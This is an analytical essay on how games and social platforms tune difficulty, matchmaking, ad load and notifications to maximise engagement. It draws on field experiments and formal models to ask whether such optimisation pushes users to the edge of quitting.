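Game designers deal with frustration more openly than feed designers do, because a game has to be hard enough to be worth playing. Dynamic difficulty adjustment means making a game easier or harder while someone plays it. Designers used to follow rules of thumb, such as helping a player who kept failing. *Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment for Maximized Engagement in Digital Games* (2017), which describes a system at the American publisher Electronic Arts (EA), replaced these rules with the single goal of keeping each player in the game for as long as possible. *DL-DDA* (2021) summarises this goal as maximising the expected number of rounds.

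Suppose a player has 20 levels left and quits after 1 per cent of wins and 5 per cent of losses. If every attempt succeeds, they will play about 18 rounds on average, because they soon run out of levels. If only one attempt in twenty succeeds, they will play about 21, because losing drives them away. At a success rate of 30 per cent they will play about 24, which is close to the maximum for a constant success rate. The setting that produces the most play therefore makes this player fail more than two attempts in three. EA's system, by contrast, can change the odds as the player progresses. EA used it in several games, and engagement rose by up to 9 per cent, with no clear effect on revenue.

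Players may not notice when a game adjusts its difficulty. One EA patent, summarised in Patent Arcade's *U.S. Patent no. 10,286,323*, describes software that changes a level's difficulty by choosing a different seed, the number used to generate the level. *Realtime dynamic modification and optimization of gameplay parameters* (Aghdaie, Kolen and colleagues, 2018), a patent application for EA, describes adjustments that "may not be detectable" by users.

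The best evidence on what such adjustments do comes from a field experiment with about 330,000 players of a free puzzle game similar to Candy Crush. Ascarza, Netzer and Runge (2025) analysed the results in *Personalized game design for improved user retention and monetization in freemium games*. Each midnight, the company counted the rounds each person had played in the past week and classed anyone with fewer than 20 as at risk of leaving. It then gave a random group of these players easier boards. For those who had played five rounds or fewer, matching colours were twice as likely to appear together.

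On the first day, the easier boards raised the share of rounds that players won from 37 to 51 per cent, and they raised the share of players who returned the next day from 29.5 to 32.2 per cent. Over the following month, players with easier boards played about ten more rounds each, and the company's overall engagement rose by roughly 20 per cent. These effects are far larger than Kuaishou's, partly because the comparison group got no adjustment and the company chose players who were already drifting away.

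The company had expected an easier game to reduce revenue, since it sells aids for passing difficult levels. Players used fewer aids per round but spent more overall. Part of the increase came from "gates", which appear every 20 levels from level 40 and make players either wait five days or pay about a dollar to continue. Players are more likely to quit at a gate than elsewhere, but the company keeps the gates because they bring in money. Players who had been given the easier boards were almost a fifth more likely to pay in a given round at a gate, although the chance was still about one in 800.

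A system that only tries to keep people from leaving should move them away from the point of aversion. This company does that with easier puzzles, then uses the gates to push players back towards that point. Progress on the easier boards leaves players more willing to pay when a gate blocks them.

### Choosing the opponent

A company can't make both players win a two-person game, but it can choose who plays whom. Most matchmaking systems pair players of similar skill. In *EOMM* (engagement-optimised matchmaking), Chen, Aghdaie and colleagues (2017) proposed pairing players so that as few as possible would leave. Several of the method's inventors worked at EA.

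They began with data from a popular EA game on how often players stopped for at least a week after different sequences of results. After three losses in a row, 5.1 per cent stopped, compared with 4.9 per cent after two wins and a loss and 3.7 per cent after three wins. One of the lowest rates, about 2.6 per cent, came after two losses followed by a win.

The system estimates each player's risk of leaving by multiplying the chance of each result by the risk that would follow it. It then chooses the set of pairs with the lowest total:

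total risk = the sum, over all pairs, of (risk for player A + risk for player B)

Suppose Ana has just lost twice, and two possible opponents, Ben and Cem, have each won twice. Leaving out draws, if Ana wins, her risk of leaving is 2.6 per cent and her opponent's is 4.9, a total of 7.5. If she loses, the total is 5.1 + 3.7 = 8.8. Ben is as good as Ana, so a match with him has an expected total of 8.15. Cem is weaker, and Ana would beat him four times in five, so the expected total is 7.76. The system would therefore match Ana with Cem, who will probably lose. Chen and colleagues also show that the system will pair equally skilled players if only the latest result affects the risk of leaving and fewer players leave after a draw than after a match with a winner and a loser.

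Chen and colleagues tested the method only in a simulation, which they based on 36.9 million real matches. They counted how many players would play again within eight hours. In waiting pools of 200 to 500 players, the method kept 0.3 to 0.9 per cent more players per round than pairing by skill, but in a pool of 100, pairing by skill did better. They extrapolate the average gain of 0.7 per cent to 15 per cent more players after 20 rounds. But nearly half the simulated players stop after each round, so only about two in a million would finish 20 rounds, and a 15 per cent increase would add almost no players.

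A newer model gives larger predicted gains by planning several matches ahead. *Matchmaking Strategies for Maximizing Player Engagement in Video Games* first analyses players who quit only after a losing streak, then extends the model to data from an online chess site, where it predicts that such planning would produce 4 to 6 per cent more engagement than pairing by skill. In INFORMS's *Smarter Matchmaking—Not Just Equal Skill—Could Keep Millions More Gamers Playing* (2026), one of the paper's authors, Xiao Lei, said that "fairness and engagement are not always the same thing". This result also comes from applying a model to past matches, and no one has yet tested the method by choosing opponents for chess players.

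### What publishers say they use

Many players believe that publishers already arrange wins and losses. Some sued EA in California, alleging that it adjusted difficulty to push them into buying loot boxes, which are packs of random items (Francis, 2021). They dropped the case in February 2021. In *Fair Play & Dynamic Difficulty Adjustment*, EA says that it had given them technical information and access to its engineers, and that the difficulty-adjustment technology was never in its FIFA, Madden or NHL games. This is compatible with the 2017 paper, whose example was games with levels, but EA's statement doesn't mention matchmaking. In August 2025, the makers of Marvel Rivals, a team shooting game, did deny using engagement-optimised matchmaking (Endless Mode, *Marvel Rivals Devs Promise To Explain Matchmaking System After Player Backlash*, 2025). There is good evidence that publishers have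 adjusted difficulty to keep people playing, but much weaker evidence that any have chosen opponents based on a player's predicted risk of leaving.

Publishers use retention to decide how closely to match players by skill. Activision's *Matchmaking Series* (2024) describes a test in early 2024 in which half of the North American players of a Call of Duty game got looser matching. Fewer of these players returned within two weeks, except among the most skilled tenth, and the least skilled 80 per cent quit more matches before the end. When Activision tried tighter matching, 90 per cent of players quit less often, but the best players had a worse time. The company didn't adopt the change, so it didn't simply choose the matching that most players would tolerate longest. These results don't contradict Chen and colleagues, because looser matching produces mismatches for everyone, while their method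 would create a mismatch only where it makes a player less likely to leave.

### Coming back and being glad to

Engineers often treat retention as a measure of satisfaction. Cai and colleagues say that it reflects satisfaction. *Uncertainty as Remedy* (2026), which reports a seven-day test on a short-video platform, counts retention, time in the app and watch time as "user satisfaction metrics". This is partly reasonable, because most people would probably choose a more varied feed and fewer hopeless matches if a company asked them. Activision also has some direct evidence from its surveys, in which players report less fun when more people quit matches early. But it admits that it has no direct measure of fun, and having fun during a match is different from being glad to have played for four hours.

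Kuaishou's formula also does not count any return as too soon. If someone who used to open the app once each evening starts opening it every twenty minutes at work, the system records a large improvement, whether they enjoy using it that often or wish they could stop.

Liu and colleagues mention that their model can include "no recommendation" as a choice with a value of zero, which could separate the two cases. The system would then show nothing once every topic was worth less than zero to the viewer. For this to work, the company would need a measure of value that can be negative, such as viewers' own reports of regret. Watch time can't be negative, so a system that measures value by watch time would never stop recommending.

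## How many adverts and notifications will people put up with?

Facebook's adverts reduce the time people spend there only slightly, whereas people who get frequent notifications can learn to ignore them or turn them off. An advert brings in money each time someone sees it, so a company may keep adding adverts even when they reduce long-term use. A notification brings in no money by itself and is worth sending only if it increases use, so a company that thinks far enough ahead should stop adding notifications once the next one would reduce long-term use.

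### Adverts as a price

Ad load is the share of what a user sees that is advertising. Economists often treat it as a price, except that people give attention instead of money. A feed with one advert in eight posts takes more attention than a feed with one in twenty, and people may respond by scrolling less. The elasticity measures how strongly they respond. If a 10 per cent rise in ad load cuts the time someone spends by 1 per cent, the elasticity is 0.1, ignoring the minus sign.

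If advertisers pay a fixed price, showing a user 1 per cent more adverts raises a free platform's income as long as the user cuts their time by less than 1 per cent. The most profitable ad load is the one at which the two effects cancel:

ad load = time spent ÷ time lost per unit of ad load

Suppose Ravi and Elena would each spend 60 minutes a day on a feed without adverts. Each extra advert per hundred posts shortens Ravi's daily use by one minute and Elena's by two. The platform earns most from Ravi with 30 adverts per hundred posts and most from Elena with 15. Both then spend 30 minutes a day on the feed, and Ravi sees twice as many adverts per post because he minds them half as much. A company could therefore halve people's use without wanting to annoy anyone.

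*Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues, 2026) derives a fuller version of this rule, in which advertisers may pay less per advert when the platform shows more of them. If the effect on users' friends is ignored, the best ad load is the point at which showing 1 per cent more adverts reduces time spent and the advert price by percentages that add up to 1. Taking friends into account lowers the best ad load further, because a person who leaves makes the platform less useful to the people they know.

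### Hiding the adverts

To measure the elasticity, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues recruited 1,810 American Facebook users, who installed a browser extension on their computers. For six weeks the extension only recorded what they saw and did. It then hid nearly all adverts from 413 of them, while a comparison group of 414 saw Facebook as usual.

Hiding the adverts reduced ad load by 82 per cent. People looked at 9 per cent more posts and comments and spent 6 per cent more active time, about 40 seconds a day. Dividing the change in time by the change in ad load gives an elasticity of 0.07. In the main analysis, the extra time was small enough to be due to chance. When the researchers reduced the influence of a few extremely heavy users, the increase became statistically significant and the elasticity rose to 0.16, which is still a weak reaction. The effects were about the same after nineteen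 weeks, and people without adverts did not spend noticeably less time on rival platforms.

Facebook users in general may react somewhat more strongly than those in the study did. The researchers recruited participants through Facebook adverts, so people who detest adverts probably didn't take part. The extension also worked only on computers, although many people use Facebook mainly on a phone.

Another part of the experiment kept the number of adverts the same but replaced each person's adverts with ones Facebook had chosen for somebody else. This made no clear difference to active time in the first six weeks, but over nineteen weeks active time fell by 13 per cent compared with a separate control group. Badly chosen adverts therefore seem to have reduced people's active time by more than removing adverts increased it, though up to half the participants had dropped out by then. A platform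 that measures only the number of adverts could miss much of what makes them annoying.

### Nine years without adverts

Experiments lasting six or even nineteen weeks may be too short to measure how adverts wear people down. In an experiment by Huang, Reiley and Riabov (2018), the internet radio service Pandora gave almost 35 million listeners different numbers of adverts for 21 months. Listeners' sensitivity to adverts was three times what a one-month test would have shown. Adverts can also lose value without driving people away. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Focusing on the Long-term*, used the term "ads blindness" for their finding that people who had seen poor adverts on Google became less likely to click on later ones. Google used the results to justify halving the number of adverts in its mobile search.

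In a much longer test, running since 2013, Facebook shows no adverts in the main feed to 0.5 per cent of its users, chosen at random when they join. Goodman, Henry de Frahan and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer Demand and Market Competition with Time-Intensive Goods*, used this experiment to estimate that adverts reduce daily use by 2 minutes on Facebook and 0.62 minutes on Instagram, with elasticities of 0.09 and 0.04 respectively. Goodman and colleagues worked for Meta when the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), an American competition regulator, sued the company, alleging that it held market power in social networking. But Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues, whose listed funders do not include Meta, got a similar figure for Facebook by a different method.

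Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) used the same holdout in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* to test whether adverts make Facebook less valuable to its users. In 2022 they asked 53,083 people in thirteen countries whether they would deactivate Facebook for a month in return for a random sum between $5 and $100. A small random sample of those who said yes later received a real offer. From the answers, the researchers estimated the median willingness to accept, the smallest payment for which a person would give up a product for a set time. It was $31.95 for people without adverts and $31.04 for people with them. A survey of this size would probably have detected a difference of $3.18 or more.

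Four of the seven authors were Meta employees, but a more important limitation is that Facebook invited only people who had used it within the past month. This excluded anyone whom adverts had already driven away, so the result describes tolerance only among those who stayed. Of the people who saw the invitation, 3.1 per cent of those without adverts completed the survey, against 2.4 per cent of those with adverts.

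Goodman and colleagues use the same holdout but estimate that Facebook's adverts impose a much larger cost, equivalent to a 70-cent daily tax on each user, or about $21 a month. Part of the gap may be because they estimate an average, which heavy users pull up, while Brynjolfsson and colleagues report a median. Goodman and colleagues also assume that use falls in a straight line as its cost rises. In the survey, any benefit from adverts, such as discovering a product, would offset the annoyance. So there is good evidence that adverts barely change how long people stay on Facebook, but weaker evidence that people hardly mind them.

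### Why Facebook does not show more

With elasticities between 0.04 and 0.16, the simple rule implies that Facebook could earn more by showing many more adverts. Goodman and colleagues consider three reasons why it doesn't show more. People may leave in larger numbers once their friends do, so the whole network could react more strongly than a few people in an experiment. More adverts may also lower what advertisers will pay. And because Meta owns both Facebook and Instagram, adding adverts to one can take advertisers' money from the other.

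The fuller rule suggests how much the price of adverts might matter. If users' time contributes only 0.09 to the total of 1, and we leave friends out of the calculation, the price would have to contribute about 0.91. Facebook's current ad load would then be the most profitable one only if each 1 per cent increase in adverts lowered their price by about 0.9 per cent. In that case, Facebook stops adding adverts mainly because advertisers would pay too little for more of them, well before most users would think of leaving.

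These experiments compare the usual number of adverts with almost none. They don't test what would happen if Facebook doubled the number, and people who barely notice one advert in eight posts might not tolerate one in four. But the experiments give little support to the idea that Facebook's adverts already keep most people close to quitting.

### Different adverts loads for different people

Some people may be much closer to their limit than an average suggests, especially if the platform gives each person a different number of adverts. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues found large differences between people that persisted from day to day. Adverts made up 12.8 per cent of the average participant's Facebook feed, with a standard deviation of 4.6 percentage points between people. Fixed differences between individuals explained 67 per cent of the daily variation on Facebook, 70 per cent on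 X and 72 per cent on Reddit. Age was the best predictor the researchers measured, but it explained very little.

The pattern partly fits the rule about showing more adverts to people who tolerate them better. Participants whom a statistical model predicted to be more sensitive to adverts had ad loads almost 2 percentage points lower. People with many Facebook friends also saw fewer adverts, as the theory predicts if their leaving would affect others. People who were worth more to advertisers saw more.

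None of this establishes that Facebook estimates each person's patience. Advertisers compete harder for some people, which could produce lasting differences even if Facebook did not measure tolerance. The prediction of sensitivity is also rough, because it relied on the hiding experiment, which had only about 800 participants. During the experiment, Facebook sent the same share of adverts to people whose extension was hiding them, even though their clicks on adverts fell by 58 per cent. A system that constantly tested how much each person would bear would probably have reacted. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that Facebook treats a person's sensitivity to adverts as stable.

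### Why a short-sighted system sends every notification

A notification system can always show nothing, an option that Liu and colleagues only mentioned for their video model. A system that optimises only for the next click will never take that option. O'Brien, Wu and colleagues (2022) explain why in *Should I send this notification?*, an account of their work at Twitter, now X. Any notification has some chance of being opened, however small, and an unsent one has none, so sending always scores higher. The harm comes later, when the person ignores the next alert, turns notifications off or deletes the app.

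Companies first used fixed rules to limit notifications. Facebook (2012) told developers on its platform to notify only people who had used their app in the last 28 days. It also said it might block apps that sent many notifications if people clicked on fewer than 17 per cent of them. Facebook set these rules because one annoying app could make people less receptive to notifications from every other app. Twitter set a daily limit for each type of user and sent a notification only if the predicted chance of the user opening it exceeded a threshold.

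O'Brien and colleagues replaced the fixed threshold with a model of how one notification affects people's responses to later ones. The model tracks each person's streak, the number of notifications in a row that they have opened or ignored. In Twitter's records, people on a streak of ignored notifications were less likely than usual to open the next one, and people on a streak of opened notifications were more likely to.

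An invented example shows how this can make it better to wait. Suppose a person opens 10 per cent of notifications. Ignoring one lowers the chance to 9.5 per cent for the next ten, which costs 0.05 expected openings. Opening one raises it to 11 per cent for the next ten, which gains 0.1. If p is the chance that they will open the notification now waiting, the value of sending it is:

p + (0.1 × p) − 0.05 × (1 − p)

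For a notification with a 20 per cent chance, this comes to 0.18, so the system should send it. At 2 per cent, it comes to −0.027, so the system should wait for a better one. The break-even chance is about 4.3 per cent. Twitter's model calculated such thresholds for every combination of streak and six types of user, taking many future notifications into account.

It is hard to tell how much of the pattern is caused by notifications. Someone who ignores every notification on weekdays and opens every one at weekends will produce long streaks, but their next response depends on the day, not the streak. O'Brien and colleagues therefore tried versions that treated 20, 40 or 60 per cent of the pattern as caused by notifications. In a 33-day experiment, they compared these versions with the old threshold and with sending every notification up to the daily limit.

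| Method | Notifications sent | Share opened | Daily users |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Send everything, usual limit | +16.8% | −12.0% | +0.41% |
| Send everything, limit raised by two | +25.0% | −15.5% | +0.50% |
| Long-term model, 20% causal | −5.8% | +8.0% | +0.20% |
| Long-term model, 40% causal | −13.1% | +14.5% | −0.34% |
| Long-term model, 60% causal | −12.7% | +14.7% | −0.22% |

O'Brien and colleagues favour the version that treated 20 per cent as causal, because it sent fewer notifications and still had more daily users than the old system. Sending every notification increased daily users even more, so Twitter would have had to give up some activity, at least for those 33 days, to interrupt people less. But anyone who opens a notification counts as a daily user, which favours sending more, and people turn notifications off too rarely for the experiment to measure a change. The experiment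 therefore could not establish whether the extra notifications would eventually have led people to leave Twitter.

### Fewer notifications, more visits

LinkedIn has reported getting more visits while sending fewer notifications. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* (Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2022) covers alerts that can wait, such as news of a colleague's work anniversary. LinkedIn had been sending an alert whenever doing so raised the predicted chance of a visit by more than a set proportion. The new system instead learned from past records when waiting would bring more visits in total. In a one-week test, visits rose by 0.30 per cent, notifications fell by 3.49 per cent, and the number of notification types and senders that people unfollowed fell by 4.37 per cent.

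For urgent notifications as well, LinkedIn put a cost on sending. Prabhakar, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-objective Optimization of Notifications Using Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained a system to maximise:

reward = (w₁ × visits) + (w₂ × predicted clicks) − (w₃ × notifications sent)

LinkedIn chooses the weights w₁ to w₃, much as a platform chooses the weights in a feed's ranking score. A larger w₃ makes the system send fewer notifications. The system LinkedIn adopted increased visits by 0.24 per cent and weekly users by 0.18 per cent while sending 1.73 per cent fewer notifications. A version with a less cautious learning method sent 7.72 per cent more notifications, and weekly users fell by 0.69 per cent. Sending too many notifications can therefore reduce use even within the span of a test.

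*Generative Sequential Notification Optimization via Multi-Objective Decision Transformers* (Ocejo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes LinkedIn's later system, which can send a full alert, add only a small badge to the app's icon, or do neither. The system was trained on sequences of past decisions and their results. Engineers set a good outcome as the target, for instance one better than about 70 per cent of those predicted for similar circumstances, and the model predicts which action would lead to it. In one-week tests, visits rose by 0.72 per cent and notifications fell by 1.68 per cent compared with the previous system.

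These results suggest that LinkedIn had been sending some notifications that did not benefit the company. But they compare two ways of choosing notifications, so the extra visits may be due more to better timing than to fewer notifications. A week is also a short time for measuring fatigue, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test effects over a longer period, such as a year.

### Who still gets the alert

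Sending fewer notifications overall can mean sending more to the people who are least likely to come back on their own. Meta (2022) describes how Instagram changed its daily digest of friends' stories, which are posts that disappear after a day. Instagram had been sending the digest to people who were likely to click on it, but many of them were heavy users who would have seen the stories anyway. It therefore ran an experiment that dropped half the digests at random, and trained a model to estimate:

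effect of sending = chance of being active if sent − chance of being active if not sent

Suppose a heavy user has a 95 per cent chance of opening Instagram without the digest and 96 per cent with it, while an occasional user's chances are 20 and 28 per cent. The heavy user may be more likely to click, but the digest raises the occasional user's chance of opening Instagram by eight times as much. Under the new method, Instagram sent substantially fewer digests and engagement did not decline.

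The method sends fewer notifications to people who would use Instagram anyway and concentrates on people who might otherwise stay away. Some of them will be glad of the reminder. Others may be trying to use Instagram less, and the formula gives them higher priority if an alert is likely to undo their effort.

Instagram also tries to avoid repetition. In a later post, Meta explains that repeated alerts about the same friend or part of the app can feel like spam and make people turn notifications off. Instagram now lowers a notification's score for each way in which it resembles a recent one. If the penalty is 40 per cent for the same author and 20 per cent for the same type of post, a notification that repeats both keeps 0.6 × 0.8 = 48 per cent of its score. Meta reports that this reduced the number of notifications and raised the share that people clicked on, but it gives no figures.

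Companies have also started to consider what people do after they click. *HGenPush* (2026) describes a video notification system that learns both from clicks and from what people watch afterwards. Giving more weight to videos with long watch times made the system much worse at predicting clicks. Comparing each video with others the same person watched in that session avoided most of this loss, and people finished and liked more of the videos. This would help to filter out misleading alerts, though the system still treats watching as the sign of a good alert.

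### Meta's year-long test

The strongest case for restraint comes from a test in which Facebook sent some people only the few notifications most relevant to them. *Analytics at Meta* (2023), a blog entry, quotes an account of the test by five Meta data scientists. At first, these people visited Facebook less, which is the result a short test would have found. The team suspected that people who were more satisfied would eventually use Facebook more, so it kept the experiment running for a year. The lost visits slowly returned, and by the end people who received fewer notifications were using Facebook more than the comparison group. The team attributes this to people opening the app more often of their own accord when they were interrupted less.

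The quoted account gives no figures for the loss or the later gain. People in the test received notifications that were more relevant as well as fewer, so the result does not show how much each change contributed. The loss came before the gain, so if Facebook had stopped after 33 days, it might well have concluded that more notifications were better. This matters for interpreting Twitter's experiment, because it is not known whether Twitter's extra daily users would also have disappeared over a year.

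The test also gives a company that cares only about engagement a good reason to interrupt people less. This complicates the accusation that companies keep use just below the point of aversion, because a company would cut notifications whether it wanted to spare its users or just to stop them from turning notifications off. Engadget (2018) reported that Facebook had promised to send fewer alerts about friends joining Messenger, its messaging app, to people who enjoyed them less. To tell the two motives apart, one would need to know what Facebook did with alerts that people disliked but that still brought them back a year later.

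## Does maximising engagement push people to the edge of leaving?

In theory it can, if a platform can adjust its content finely and knows its users well. Experiments like Facebook's compare a few settings of one feature, whereas a formal model can show where the tuning would end if a company kept adopting whatever raised use. In three such models, the platform raises engagement until users are no better off than if they stayed away, so one more irritation would make them quit. Users do better when they differ from one another, when the platform knows less about them, or when its content can't hold them for as long.

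### Watching more than you want

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, treat a person as having two selves. The reflective self decides whether to visit a platform and knows what it wants from the visit. The impulsive self reacts only to the item on the screen, but reacts faster. If an item appeals to the impulsive self, the person goes on to the next one before the reflective self can object. The paper compares this to a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest who empties the bowl may have loved the chips, or may be hoping the host will move the bowl.

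The model uses four numbers:

- v is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it still wants more.
- W is the value of what the person could do elsewhere in the same time.
- q is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- p is the content's moreishness, the chance that an item triggers one more whether or not the person still wants to continue.

While the person still wants more, each item brings a net gain of v − W, and this part of the visit lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. After that, further items are worth nothing to them, but they can leave only when an item fails to appeal to the impulsive self. This adds p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs them W in lost time. The totals are:

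session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Utility means how much better off the visit leaves the person, as the reflective self judges it. If the expected utility is negative, the person doesn't visit, so the session length is zero.

Suppose v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.8. The person wants five items on average and gains 1 from each.

| Moreishness (p) | Unwanted items | Session length | Utility |
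| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 1/2 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 3/4 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 5/6 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 7/8 | 7 if they visited | 0 | −2 if they visited |

Each unwanted item lengthens the session by one and reduces the person's utility by one. Sessions are longest at p = 5/6, where the visit is worth nothing to the person. If the content is any more moreish, the person stops coming and the session length drops from ten to zero.

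Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the same thing happens for any fixed v, W and q, as long as the visit is worthwhile when p is zero. Raising p adds unwanted items, so it lengthens sessions and lowers utility. If utility is still above zero, the platform can raise p slightly, keep the person and get a longer session, so no setting with positive utility can give the longest session. A setting with negative utility gives no session at all. The longest session must therefore come where utility is exactly zero, assuming that someone who would gain nothing either way still visits. Setting the utility formula to zero gives:

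p/(1 − p) = (v − W) / ((1 − q) × W)

In the example the right-hand side is 5, so p is 5/6.

In this model, Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform wants to make its users as happy as possible but can see only how long they stay. It therefore relies on revealed preference, the assumption that what people do shows what they want. This would work well if no content were moreish. With p at zero, raising q from 0.8 to 0.9 keeps people interested for longer, and both session length and utility rise from 5 to 10. Raising p from zero to 5/6 also doubles session length to 10, but it reduces utility from 5 to zero. A team looking at average session length would see the same increase in both cases and adopt either change.

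The platform would learn of its mistake when people suddenly quit. In practice this could take a while, because people may not judge what a visit is worth to them as accurately as the model assumes. If they need months to realise that their visits aren't worthwhile, a two-week A/B test could favour a setting that will eventually make them quit.

Asking people after each session how satisfied they were could reveal the problem sooner. When p is greater than q, as in the example, where p is 5/6, utility falls with session length once sessions are long enough. If no content is moreish, people with longer sessions gain more.

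### Content that is both moreish and good

Kleinberg and colleagues also consider a case in which the value of each item rises with its moreishness. Suppose v = 2 + p in the earlier example. As p goes from zero to about 0.55, utility rises from 5 to 6.5 and session length from 5 to 6.2, so the platform and the user both gain. Beyond that point, sessions keep getting longer while utility falls, reaching zero at a p of about 0.905, when the average session is 14.5 items long. A platform that maximises session length would therefore go past the best point for the user and again bring them to the edge of leaving.

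Users keep some of the benefit if no available content is moreish enough to remove all of it. If p can't go above 1/2 in the original example, the longest possible session is six items and leaves the person with a utility of 4. Kleinberg and colleagues prove more generally that maximising session length reduces users' utility only slightly if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. For example, suppose p is never above 0.05, every kind of content has a value between 1.95 and 2.05, and the user's best session lasts five items. Maximising session length then reduces the user's utility by at most about 0.6.

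The condition about value matters because a platform can also lengthen sessions by making each item less useful. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would be enough. Viewers might spend an hour on the series without any loss of self-control.

### Making a rational person wait

*Engagement Maximization* (Hébert and Zhong, 2022) shows that a platform can bring people to the edge of leaving even if they are not impulsive. In the model, the user wants information to help with a decision, values time correctly and can leave at any moment. The platform profits from the user's attention, so it earns less if it gives the most useful information immediately.

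In one example, a user must choose between two options that are equally likely to be right. The right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one −1, so guessing is worth zero on average. Each unit of time spent waiting subtracts 2 from the user's payoff. The platform can choose how reliable a recommendation to send, but the user can absorb only a limited amount of information at a time, so a more reliable recommendation must take longer to arrive on average.

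| | Best for the user | Better for the platform |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance that the recommendation is right | 73% | 92% |
| Expected value of the decision | 0.46 | 0.83 |
| Average wait | 0.11 | 0.40 |
| Cost of waiting | 0.22 | 0.81 |
| User's gain | 0.24 | 0.02 |

The platform gets more than three and a half times as much attention. The user makes a better decision, but the wait cancels nearly all the benefit. If the platform makes the recommendation slightly rarer and more reliable still, so that the average wait is about 0.42, the user's gain falls to zero.

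The recommendation is always as likely to arrive in the next minute as it was in the first, so a user who found it worthwhile to start waiting has no reason to give up halfway. The freedom to leave guarantees only that the user expects to do no worse than by guessing. Hébert and Zhong prove that a strategy of this kind is best for the platform even when the platform can choose from a much wider range of signals. In the version forthcoming in *Theoretical Economics*, they call it "dilution", because the platform mixes rare, highly informative items with material that tells the user nothing.

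A platform that maximises the user's time would delay the answer even if the user could take in all the information at once. Revealing the right choice immediately would give the user a gain of 1. The platform would instead withhold it for half a unit of time on average, and the wait would cancel the user's entire gain.

Hébert and Zhong assume that the platform knows the user's preferences perfectly and controls everything the user learns. They describe this as the state that platforms aim to reach with unlimited data and computing power. The result changes if no single item can shift the user's opinion much. The user then gradually becomes more certain and leaves as soon as further information isn't worth the time, because the platform can't take them past this point with one decisive item. When the user is deciding between only two possibilities, as in the example, the platform can do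 no better than give them the information they would have chosen, and they keep the full 0.24.

Most feeds probably don't closely match the original assumptions, since few posts settle an important decision, and X's published code has no rule for holding good posts back. But a system that learns from total use might come to hold them back because doing so increases use, even if nobody programmed it to.

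### Competing with clickbait

Most social platforms choose which posts to recommend but don't make the posts themselves. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) studies what creators do when a platform ranks posts by engagement. Each creator decides how much effort to put into quality and how much to use tricks such as clickbait headlines or offensive language. Both increase engagement, but tricks take less effort. Users like quality, dislike tricks and refuse any post that would leave them worse off. The platform recommends the post with the highest engagement among those the user would accept.

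In a simple version, suppose that tricks are free and that:

engagement = quality + tricks

user's utility = 1 + quality − tricks

A creator who invests nothing in quality and adds 0.6 of clickbait leaves readers with a utility of 0.4. A rival can take the recommendation by adding 0.7, and the first creator can reply with 0.8. This continues until both reach 1, where utility is zero and any more would drive readers away. A third creator who invests 0.5 in quality can add 1.5 of clickbait and beat both of them, but readers' utility is still zero because the additional clickbait cancels out the extra quality.

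If the platform recommended acceptable posts at random, creators would have no reason to put effort into quality or tricks, and users would get a utility of 1. Immorlica and colleagues prove that when all users are alike and a post made without effort has some value, ranking by engagement leaves users worse off than random recommendations. This remains true when tricks take effort, although some creators may then stop short of the limit and leave users a little utility.

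In this model, competition among creators pushes users to the edge of leaving, even if no one intends it. The platform refuses to recommend posts that would drive people away, and creators compete right up to that limit. X's attempt to stop rewarding posts that beg for replies suggests that creators respond to ranking in this way, but it doesn't suggest that they take everything users would otherwise gain.

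The model also predicts that quality and tricks rise together, because readers will tolerate more clickbait from a better post. To check this, Immorlica and colleagues used a survey in which 1,730 people assessed posts from their Twitter feeds. They measured tricks by the anger in a post and quality by its number of likes. The correlation was 0.13 in feeds ranked by engagement and 0.09 in chronological feeds. These results only weakly support the prediction. People may like an angry post because they share the anger, which would produce the correlation even if angry posts were no better than others. The data also don't show how much people gained from reading the posts.

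### When users differ

All three models give their starkest results when the platform has only one kind of user. Suppose instead that the platform in Kleinberg and colleagues' model has two users, Mia and Tom, and must give both the same content. Mia has the values from the earlier example, with v = 2. Tom enjoys the content more, with v = 3.

At p = 5/6, each views ten items. Mia gains nothing, but Tom has a utility of 5. Raising p to 10/11 would bring Tom to his limit at 15 items, but Mia would leave. The total would fall from 20 items to 15, so the platform stays at 5/6 and Tom keeps his gain. With three people like Tom and one like Mia, the higher setting would increase the total from 40 items to 45, so the platform would choose it and lose Mia. A single setting may therefore leave some people at the edge of leaving and others far from it, while the least interested have already left.

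The clickbait model also becomes more complicated when users differ in how much clickbait they tolerate. If creators aim at people who dislike clickbait, a more tolerant user who sees the same posts will gain from them. Immorlica and colleagues construct cases with two kinds of user where ranking by engagement leaves people better off overall than random recommendations if the two groups have fairly similar tolerances, but can leave them worse off if the tolerances are far apart.

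When there are many different groups, ranking by engagement can produce less engagement than ranking by quality would. Each creator aims at a small group, so the possible reward is too small to justify much investment in quality. Even a platform that cares only about engagement might therefore do better to rank by quality, if it could measure quality directly.

A platform could in principle bring everyone to their own limit by giving each person a different feed, but it would need to know how much each person will bear. In *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms*, Chen, Li and Preuss (2026) examine a platform that doesn't know this. It can work out which topics people like, but not how much they value good content, which may depend on their mood or free time.

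Suppose Asha would put up with at most ten adverts to use a feed, and Bram at most six. A platform that knew this would show Asha ten and Bram six, and neither would gain anything from using it. If it can't tell them apart, it does better by showing each of them six adverts, for a total of 12, than by showing ten and losing Bram, for a total of 10. Asha then keeps a gain worth four adverts. The platform could try to recover some of that gain by also offering a longer feed with more adverts, but Asha would choose it only if it left her at least as well off as Bram's version. In the full model, the least interested viewers gain nothing, while those who value the content more keep more of the benefit.

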